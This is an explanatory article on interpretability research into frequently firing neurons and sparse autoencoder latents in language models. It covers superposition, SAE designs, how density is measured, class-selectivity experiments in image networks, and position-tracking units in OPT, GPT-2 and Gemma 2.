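# Neurons and Features That Fire on Much of the Input and Still Have Clear Functions

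## Neurons, learned latents and how often they fire

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what such a network computes internally, often examine one unit at a time. A unit can be a neuron, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a direction in the space of the model's internal vectors, and its activation is one number for each piece of text. The best-known units respond to something rare. For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found one in its model Claude that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Other units are active on a tenth, a half or nearly all of a text, whatever its subject, and researchers have disagreed about whether these mean anything. Some have one describable function, such as marking how far into a document the current word is or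 adjusting how confident the prediction is.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a residual stream, in which the vector for a token at any depth equals its original embedding plus the sum of everything earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

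Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. For the current token, an attention head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes a vector from each of those tokens and adds their weighted sum to the current token's stream. The MLP works on each token separately. It computes a list of numbers from the stream, passes each through a nonlinear activation function, and uses the results to scale a set of vectors that it adds back to the stream. Each number on that list is the activation of one neuron, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

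After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final stream vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Neurons are an obvious place to look for meaning because the activation function acts on each one individually. The residual stream has no such built-in units. Elhage and colleagues point out that, in principle, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore have to find a direction in the stream to treat as a unit. Projecting the stream vector onto that direction gives one number per token.

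### Why researchers hoped for sparse units

Single neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The problem is widespread. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, only 5,203 (under 2 per cent) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. That figure also depends on how good GPT-4 was at writing explanations and on how short they had to be.

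A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, the features interfere, and one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small artificial networks, that the amount of interference depends on how often features occur. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more than two, because the features seldom occurred together and so seldom interfered.

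This result suggests that a feature active on most tokens is hard to store in superposition, so a model would either give it a dedicated direction or leave it out. The result gives no reason to think that models have no frequently active units. It is uncertain how far it applies to real models, because the experiments mostly gave every feature in a network the same sparsity, whereas a language model presumably has to store common and rare features together.

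If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) states the two assumptions behind this search, that activations are sums of feature directions and that only a few features are active on any input. Where both hold, recovering the features is a case of sparse coding, an older mathematical problem of finding a large set of directions such that each data point can be built from a few of them. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports an early success, in which a layer of 512 neurons was decomposed into more than 4,000 features. Researchers thus came to expect sparse units partly because they had observed them and partly because the method assumes them. A unit that fires on half of all tokens does not fit the second assumption.

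### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, taken from one place in the model, and let the dictionary contain $M$ directions, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the SAE as an encoder and a decoder:

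$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each of $M$ encoder directions and adds a bias, which gives $M$ pre-activations. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero and leaves the rest positive. The decoder multiplies each positive value by its corresponding decoder direction, then sums the products and a fixed bias vector. Lieberum and colleagues call each entry of the dictionary a latent and reserve the word "feature" for what the language model itself represents. The distinction is useful here because a latent that fires often may or may not correspond to a feature of the model.

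Training minimises a loss of the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ measures how far the latents are from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts. In the earliest SAEs for language models $\sigma$ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and $S$ was the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty). That penalty falls on the size of an activation as well as on its presence, so training shrinks activations that ought to be large.

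Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid the shrinkage with an activation function called JumpReLU. Each latent $i$ has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The penalty is the number of latents that fire on the token, known as L0, multiplied by $\lambda$. Raising a latent's threshold slightly removes its weakest activations, which lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ for each one but, on average, makes the reconstruction less accurate. Training pushes the threshold towards the point where these two effects balance. The level at which a latent starts to fire therefore depends on both the model's activations and the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

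*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses a TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets all others to zero. Since the number of active latents is fixed in advance, the loss needs no sparsity term. Whether a latent fires then depends on its rank, so the same pre-activation can count as active on one token and be set to zero on another where $k$ other latents have larger ones. To make each latent's activation independent of the others, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaces TopK with JumpReLU after training, using one shared threshold at which $k$ latents fire per token on average. A fixed $k$ also seems a poor match for text. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each one,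 and the resulting SAE used a single latent on some samples and more than 80 on others.

An SAE describes the contents of an activation vector, whereas a cross-layer transcoder approximates a computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

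### Density and what it depends on

The density of a unit is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. A latent $i$ is active when $f_i(x) > 0$, and researchers estimate its density by running the model over a large sample of text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, used 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluded special tokens such as the start-of-sequence marker. For neurons, researchers must also choose the level that counts as active, because many models use smooth activation functions under which a neuron's value is hardly ever exactly zero.

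Density is easy to measure, but it depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the language model. The densities of all latents in an SAE add up to the average number of latents active per token. In a TopK SAE with $M$ latents, that total is $k$, so the average density is $k/M$. One of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had 2,048 latents and a $k$ of 512, which makes the average density one quarter. They found many latents that fired extremely often, as these settings would lead one to expect. With 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, the average is about 0.4 per cent, so a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens has about 25 times the average density. Such a latent does need an explanation, especially because training discourages frequent firing. Under an L0 penalty, the latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss on every token where it fires, and under TopK it takes the place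 of another latent, so training should keep it only if it contributes a good deal to the reconstruction.

The threshold and the sign of the direction matter as well, as a constructed example shows. Take a direction along which the stream's projection differs from token to token, and suppose that the values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The direction carries information on every token. Latents, however, cannot take negative values, so one latent can cover only the positive half of the line. To reconstruct the negative half the SAE needs another latent pointing the opposite way, and the two together form what researchers call an antipodal pair. How dense each member looks then depends on where firing begins:

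| Threshold (in standard deviations) | Density of each latent | Share of tokens on which either fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

With a threshold of zero, a signal that is present on every token appears as two latents that each fire on half of them. With a threshold of 1.5, neither latent reaches a density of 0.1, and a researcher who looks only for dense latents will miss the signal, even though the model hasn't changed. The split can also be uneven. If the projection averages 2 instead of 0 and the threshold is zero, one latent fires on about 98 per cent of tokens and its opposite on about 2 per cent.

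The cutoff for calling a latent dense has similar effects. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Gated SAEs are an earlier design that also determines whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. They had the fewest latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. With the cutoff at 1 per cent, they had about as many dense latents as the JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with the most accurate reconstructions. Latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens made up less than 0.06 per cent of every SAE's dictionary, or at most 78 of 131,000 latents.

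### The Gemma 2 2B latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study of these latents so far, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense by default if its density exceeds 0.1, and they also use cutoffs of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.3 for some analyses. They mainly study Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25.

Sun and colleagues took most of their SAEs from Gemma Scope, a suite that Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released. The suite includes JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in this model. Sun and colleagues used the residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 latents. Google DeepMind had trained each of these SAEs on 4 billion tokens, excluding the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The densities of the latents came from Neuronpedia, a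 public website for inspecting them.

For experiments that required retraining, they trained TopK SAEs on layer 25, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, using 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They measured the densities of these latents on 100 million tokens from C4, a different web collection. A latent near the cutoff could therefore fall on either side of it depending on the SAE and the text sample. This matters less for latents that fire on a third or half of all tokens. The study also includes a TopK SAE on GPT-2, but its account of what individual latents do is based mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer. Google has since released a successor suite, Gemma Scope 2. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and contains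 transcoders as well as SAEs.

Sun and colleagues avoid the threshold problem when they test whether a latent tracks position in the text. They use the projection of the residual stream onto the latent's decoder direction, which has a signed value on every token, instead of the latent's thresholded activation. They reason that the direction itself may carry the information, whether or not the latent fires.

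## Why narrow tuning was taken as a sign of interpretability, and what a broad unit must show

A latent that tracks position does not match the usual picture of an interpretable unit. That picture comes partly from neuroscience. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) describes the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human medial temporal lobe, which responds selectively to one highly specific concept, and calls such neurons "highly interpretable". Researchers carried the idea over to artificial networks. Elhage and colleagues describe an "ideal" image classifier in which each neuron would fire only when one specific visual feature, such as the color red, is present. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) call neurons that are active only for images of a single category both "easily interpretable" and "selective". They contrast these with "confusing" neurons,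 which respond to a seemingly random mixture of images.

The reasoning behind this picture has two premises:

1. An interpretable unit stands for one concept.
2. Any one concept is present in only a few inputs.

It follows that an interpretable unit fires rarely and responds to one kind of input much more than to others. If both premises hold, a unit that fires on half of all tokens cannot be interpretable. Even then, a narrowly firing unit need not be interpretable, because it could fire on one token in a thousand and still mix ten unrelated subjects. Treating "selective" and "interpretable" as synonyms requires the further assumption that every selective unit is interpretable.

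### Quantities that every token has

The second premise is plausible for objects and topics, since most text does not mention the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also close to the sparsity assumption in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. But the premise fails for quantities that have a value on every token. Every token has a position in its document and a distance from the start of its sentence, and every next-token prediction has some uncertainty, which researchers measure as the entropy of the model's output probabilities.

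A unit that represents one of these quantities satisfies the first premise and can still fire on much of the text. Sun and colleagues argue that representing position this way is useful to a model. Predicting the full stop, for example, requires tracking how far into the sentence each token is, so the model may store position in the same direction at every token. They also found a pair of dense latents whose combined activation correlates strongly with output entropy, although the tokens on which such latents fire show no obvious pattern.

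A model could represent a quantity such as token position with a separate unit for each range. A unit for "between the 1st and 64th token" would fire on few tokens in a long document, which fits the premise. But a model could also use a single unit that rises steadily with position, and that unit would be no harder to describe.

One broad unit with a well-supported function refutes the claim that broad units cannot be interpretable, but it does not show that they usually are. Researchers tend to find such units by checking for functions they already have in mind, so the successes are not a random sample. The share of dense latents that researchers have explained is a separate question.

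There is also evidence that sparse units are easier to interpret on average. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transformer that applies a TopK limit to its neurons with transformers without one. It measures how accurately explanations of 100 neurons classify those neurons' behavior, where 0.5 is chance. The sparse model scored 0.866. Of the models without the limit, the one with the same width scored 0.667 and the one with the same prediction loss scored 0.605. This score may be too low for some broad neurons. If the language model that writes the explanations sees short excerpts without their place in the document, it cannot discover that a neuron tracks position. But the gap is large, and this probably doesn't account for all of it.

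### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity in image classifiers with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, such as cats or trucks. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the highest of these class means and $\mu_{-\max}$ the mean over all the other classes. The class selectivity index is

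$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Since the activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 to 1. A unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. If a unit averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else, its index is 0.5.

Selectivity and low density are separate properties, and a unit can have either one without the other, but the inference from narrow tuning treats them as one. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 9 on every cat image and 1 on every other image. It is active on all inputs, so its density is 1, yet its selectivity index is 0.8. If another unit fires equally strongly on a random 1 per cent of the images in each class, its density is 0.01 and its index is 0.

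Morcos and colleagues point out that the index is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, even when that information is spread across many classes.

### Whether selective units matter to image networks

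Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units contribute more to a network's performance than unselective ones. They ablated units by fixing their activations at zero, then compared the resulting increase in test loss with each unit's selectivity. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and loss increase was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The results were similar when mutual information was used in place of selectivity.

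They also found that batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, made units less selective while increasing the information each unit carried about the classes. They suggested that highly selective units might harm performance and that methods built around such units could be misleading. They noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for other features of an image.

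Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 per cent. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

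Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will look bad by chance. But chance would not explain why the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. The reply also shows why overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a narrow unit, which can affect only the few classes that depend on it, while a unit that encodes something general can affect many. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which neurons for general features strongly affected overall accuracy and neurons for class-specific features affected it less.

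Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to the reliance on ablation itself. If several units carry the same information, removing one of them changes little, even when the information is essential. Ablation also acts on a network that has already learned to work with the unit, so it cannot reveal whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They instead changed the training loss:

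$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

Without a term rewarding or penalizing selectivity, an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reached 51.57 per cent accuracy and a mean selectivity index of 0.35. A unit with that index responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the rest. At $\alpha = -1$ the mean index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At $\alpha = -3$ the index was 0.12 and accuracy was back to about its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy further. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested, to about 25 per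 cent at $\alpha = 5$. A different network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost no accuracy when selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5 and only about 2 per cent when it was cut by a factor of 20.

Penalizing selectivity in individual units could shift it into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective linear combinations, and found that these had become less selective too. When they rewarded selectivity instead, most units remained active on at least 80 per cent of inputs even after accuracy had dropped noticeably, so the reward had not simply silenced the units on most images.

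Based on these results, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggested that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring". Later work co-written by Morcos and Leavitt complicates that conclusion. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed a 50-layer network as it trained on the full ImageNet dataset. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then fell. Penalising it from the start made the final network significantly worse, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the last group of layers, selective units stayed important throughout training. Selectivity thus seems to help a large network learn, even if many of its layers can later do without it. The earlier experiments, which used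 smaller networks and simpler data, had not shown this.

All of this work measured whether selective units are important without testing whether they are interpretable. Their interpretability was inferred from their selectivity. Meta AI (2020), for example, summarised the results of Leavitt and Morcos as "easily interpretable neurons can impair DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network). The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that image networks can do much of their work with units that favor no particular class. A researcher who studies only selective units would miss that work, but the experiments don't show whether anyone could describe what the other units do. They also cover only image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. A language model has no such list, so researchers have to choose the categories themselves.

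### Three tests for a clean function

A unit has a clean function if it passes three tests:

1. A short description states what the unit tracks or does.
2. The description predicts the unit's activation on new text.
3. Changing the unit's activation changes the model's behavior in a way that fits the description.

These tests don't depend on density, so they apply equally to narrow and broad units. Researchers already use similar standards for sparse latents. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) combined auto-interpretation scores with case studies of whether individual latents had predictable effects on the model's output.

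Requiring a short description excludes units that we can describe only by listing unrelated contexts. A unit without a topic can still meet this requirement, since "how far into the document this token is" is about as short as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". The description may also refer to the model's state, such as its uncertainty, which a reader could not see from the highlighted tokens.

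A description of a dense unit has to predict the unit's activations on new text better than the best guess that ignores the text. If a unit fires on 98 per cent of tokens, guessing that it always fires is right 98 per cent of the time but explains nothing. For a unit that is nearly always on, the description should predict how strong the activation is. It also has to hold for ordinary tokens, because a researcher who looks only at a broad unit's strongest activations sees a small and perhaps unusual part of its behavior.

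Interventions can mislead in both directions. A large loss of performance is weak evidence for a particular description, because a unit that is active everywhere may add a large, nearly constant vector to the stream, and removing that vector could disrupt later layers whatever the unit tracks. It helps to compare setting the unit to its average, which removes only the variation, with setting it to zero, which also removes the constant part. The choice can matter a good deal. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than fixing them at zero. An ablation may also have no effect because other units carry the same information. Removing the bed unit of Zhou and colleagues hurt the recognition of rooms with beds and had little effect on overall accuracy, which is closer to what the test requires.

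### Three units with the same density

Density and selectivity cannot replace these tests, as a constructed example shows. Three units each fire on half of all tokens, always with an activation of 1. Unit A fires on every token in the second half of the context (the stretch of text the model reads at once) and never in the first half. Unit B fires with probability 0.25 in the first half and 0.75 in the second. Unit C fires at random. Every document fills the context, whatever its topic, so each unit has an average activation of 0.5 on every topic and a class selectivity across topics of 0, apart from small chance differences in a finite sample.

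Mutual information with position does separate them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used it to find positional neurons in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Let $T$ be the number of positions in the context, $p_t$ the fraction of texts in which the unit fires at position $t$, and $p$ its overall density. Then

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t \log\frac{p_t}{p} + (1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-p}\right]$$

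Each term measures how far the firing rate at one position departs from the overall rate. The result is in nats when the logarithms are natural, and terms of the form $0 \log 0$ count as zero.

For unit A, $p_t$ is either 0 or 1 and $p$ is 0.5, so every position contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the maximum for a unit that fires half the time. For unit B, every position contributes $0.25\log 0.5 + 0.75\log 1.5$, which is about 0.13. For unit C, $p_t$ equals $p$ everywhere, so every term is zero.

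| Unit | Density | Selectivity across topics | Mutual information with position (nats) | Best accuracy when predicting firing from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 75% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The selectivity index could also distinguish these units if the classes were the two halves of the context. Unit A would then score 1, unit B 0.5 and unit C 0. But a researcher would have to guess the right classes beforehand. A unit that switched on and off every 64 tokens would score 0 with these classes, although its mutual information with position would be 0.69.

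High mutual information does not guarantee a clean function. A unit that always fired at the same 1,024 of 2,048 positions, scattered without any order, would also reach 0.69 nats, yet the only accurate description of it would be a list of the positions. Unit B easily passes the 0.05 nats above which Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional, although position leaves much of its firing unexplained. It might respond to something in the text that becomes more common later in documents. One can guard against this by checking that the pattern stays the same in very different kinds of text. Voita and colleagues drew their texts from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code.

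Unit C has no function because the example defines it as random. For a real unit, a value of zero would rule out only position; the unit might still track uncertainty or something nobody has thought to measure. A short description predicts Unit A's firing perfectly, but that doesn't show that the model uses the unit. To test that, a researcher would have to switch the unit on near the start of a document and see whether the model's predictions become more like those it makes in the second half.

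## Units that track position and length

Trained networks contain units much like the constructed Unit A, and researchers found an early example before transformers existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained networks to predict text one character at a time, on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code. They looked most closely at LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text in order and carry a set of memory cells from each character to the next. One cell counted line length, starting each line at a high value and decaying slowly with every character until the next newline.

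An LSTM can easily count the characters in a line. At each character it multiplies a cell's old value by a number between 0 and 1, called the forget gate, and then adds a new input. If the gate stays at 0.98 and the new input is zero, a cell that starts a line at 1 is at 0.24 after 70 characters, and the rest of the network can read the length of the line from that value. The cell's value is informative at every character, so the cell is about as broad as a unit can be, yet it can be described in a few words. Karpathy and colleagues identified such a cell from its values on text, but did not change those values to see whether the network would then end its lines elsewhere. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues note in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) that other research on how networks control the length of their output goes back to LSTMs.

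A transformer has no memory cell that it updates from one token to the next, so it must get position from the input or from attention. GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models get it from the input. Before the first layer, they add a vector to each token's embedding that depends only on the token's position.

### Position neurons

Voita and colleagues nevertheless found them across the OPT family, in models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They began searching after noticing neurons that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. They selected every neuron whose mutual information with position exceeded 0.05, plotted how often it fired at each position, and sorted the plots into four types:

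| Type | How firing changes with position | What sets the density |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The neuron switches on and off repeatedly as position increases | The total length of the ranges where it fires |
| Two-sided | It always fires in one range and never in another, usually with a single cutoff between them | Where the cutoff lies |
| One-sided | It reaches only one extreme, for example never firing before some position and depending on the text afterwards | The cutoff and the text |
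| Other | Its firing rate depends on position but never settles at 0 or 1 | Position and text together |

The clearest oscillatory and two-sided neurons fire depending only on position, with the same pattern in every kind of text tested. They pass the first two tests for a clean function because a cutoff or a short list of position ranges describes each neuron and predicts when it will fire on new text.

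Their densities follow from the patterns. Voita and colleagues used texts that fill the whole context, so every position occurs equally often, and a neuron that fires on exactly half of the positions has a density of 0.5. The selection rule also favors broad neurons. A neuron's mutual information with position cannot exceed the entropy of its own firing, which for a density $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

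With natural logarithms, a neuron that fires on exactly the first five of 2,048 positions reaches only 0.017, well below the cutoff of 0.05. It would need to fire on at least 18 positions, or about 0.9 per cent, to pass. The rule therefore misses neurons like the ones that prompted the search if they fire on fewer than 18 positions, and it also misses neurons that are silent at only a handful of positions.

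Ten oscillatory neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model have firing ranges with similar shapes, shifted relative to one another. None of the ten is redundant, and together they cover every position, so their densities must add up to at least 1 and average at least 0.1, the usual cutoff for calling a unit dense. Each neuron narrows down a token's position only roughly, but the combination of neurons that are on and off locates the token much more precisely.

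In the OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, oscillatory neurons are the most common type of position neuron, but the larger models have none. Two-sided neurons also disappear between 13 and 66 billion parameters, and one-sided neurons become more common. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models probably rely less on absolute position and more on something meaningful in the text. But a larger model could also spread precise positional information over many neurons, none of which passes the cutoff alone. Examining one neuron at a time cannot distinguish these explanations.

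Position neurons also appear in GPT-2. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of the model that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized model, they found 1,253 "universal" neurons, meaning neurons with a close counterpart in the other copies. Some of these depend on position, in various patterns, and most of these position neurons are in the first three layers. Since they reappear when training starts from different weights, they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

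Universal neurons in GPT-2, which recur across copies of the model, tend to fire less often than other neurons in the same layer. The neurons that fire most often are mostly not universal, so universal position neurons cannot account for many of them. Almost all of these very active neurons write a vector nearly opposite to the direction they read, a finding that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues say they do not fully understand.

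The role of position neurons in the model is less clear. Voita and colleagues observe that the vectors these neurons write do not seem to favor any meaningful set of next tokens, so the neurons presumably act through later layers. Their method records when neurons fire but does not intervene on them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the non-universal neurons did. The neurons in early layers appeared especially important. But this experiment removed universal neurons as a group, whatever they respond to, so it cannot show what the position neurons contribute. Without an intervention on them alone, position neurons have not passed the third test.

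### Learning position without being given it

Transformers can also infer position when nothing in their input encodes it. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compared models trained without positional encoding to models with three standard kinds. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model without an encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, where lower values mean better text prediction. The model with learned position vectors reached 13.05, and the model with the best encoding, which reduces attention to distant tokens, reached 12.51.

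Researchers trained a small classifier on each layer's vectors to predict a token's position in a 1,024-token text, to test whether the model had recovered position by itself. In the first layer, the classifier did no better than chance. By the fourth layer, the vectors contained a good deal of positional information, and by the middle of the network, the classifier was about as accurate as it was on the model with learned position vectors. Both models lost much of this information in the final layers.

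Haviv and colleagues suggest that the information comes from causal attention, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The number of tokens available to it is then equal to its position. A constructed example shows how a model could use this. Suppose that an attention head gives equal weight to every available token, and that the vector it takes from the first token has a value of 1 in some direction while all the others have 0. The first token is a plausible marker, since many heads attend to it heavily whatever its content. At position $t$ the head's output in that direction is

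$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}$$

The output is 0.1 at the 10th token and 0.01 at the 100th. It falls by about 0.009 between the 10th and 11th tokens but by about a millionth between the 1,000th and 1,001st. That would fit another finding by Haviv and colleagues, that their classifier was more accurate near the start of a text.

They did not identify a head that works this way, but they tested a consequence of the idea. Masked language models, which fill in missing words, let each token attend to the tokens on both sides, so the number of available tokens does not indicate a token's position. Without a positional encoding, such a model reached a perplexity of 147.18, compared with 4.06 with learned position vectors. This supports the idea that the position information comes from causal attention. In another experiment, shuffling the tokens before the one to be predicted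 raised the causal model's loss from about 4 to about 11. This is weaker evidence that the model uses absolute position, because shuffling also destroys grammar and meaning.

Voita and colleagues connected this finding to neurons by training two 125-million-parameter models on the same data, one with position vectors and one without. The model without them also developed strong position neurons, but no oscillatory ones. The example above suggests why. A neuron that compares a steadily falling signal with a threshold can fire before or after some position, but to switch on and off several times, it would have to combine several signals that change with position in different ways. Even in the model with position vectors, oscillatory neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches and appeared only by 300,000.

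### Latents for context, paragraph and sentence position

Sparse autoencoders also learn positional latents, which need not be dense. The simplest example is the input to GPT-2 small's first layer, where the residual stream contains only a token embedding plus a position vector. An SAE trained there uses around 50 of its roughly 24,000 latents for position, and most of these respond to a limited range of positions. The position vectors of neighboring tokens point in almost the same direction, so if each position had its own latent, the loss in sparsity would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

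Sun and colleagues looked for dense latents that track position in Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and compared the projection onto each dense latent's decoder direction with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop, which stand in for position in the context, paragraph and sentence. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other and −1 if it always falls as the other rises, whether or not the relationship is linear. They counted a latent as tracking position if $\rho$ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

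Latents for position in the context appear throughout the model, while those for paragraphs and sentences occur mainly before layer 10. In layer 5, for example, latent 697 tracks position in the context, latent 8680 is active at the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 4341 at the beginnings of sentences. Sun and colleagues compare the context latents to GPT-2's position neurons and believe the other two classes are new.

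A cutoff of 0.4 is fairly lenient. Unit B in the earlier constructed example would pass, with a correlation with position of about 0.43, even though position predicts its firing only 75 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues report that the latents beyond the cutoff form groups clearly separate from the rest, and the examples they inspected do track position. Still, position can influence a latent enough for it to pass the cutoff without explaining most of its activity.

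The correlation can also miss latents that track position. A unit that switched on and off every 64 tokens over a text of 1,024 would have a $\rho$ of only about 0.1. Sun and colleagues' search finds directions that rise or fall steadily, so it would miss a counterpart of OPT's oscillatory neurons.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether latent 8680, a paragraph latent, simply counts tokens since the last newline. When they inserted extra formatting newlines into a text, the latent did not respond to them. It therefore seems to track where a paragraph begins, which distance from the last newline only approximates. The test helps describe what the latent represents but does not show whether the model uses it.

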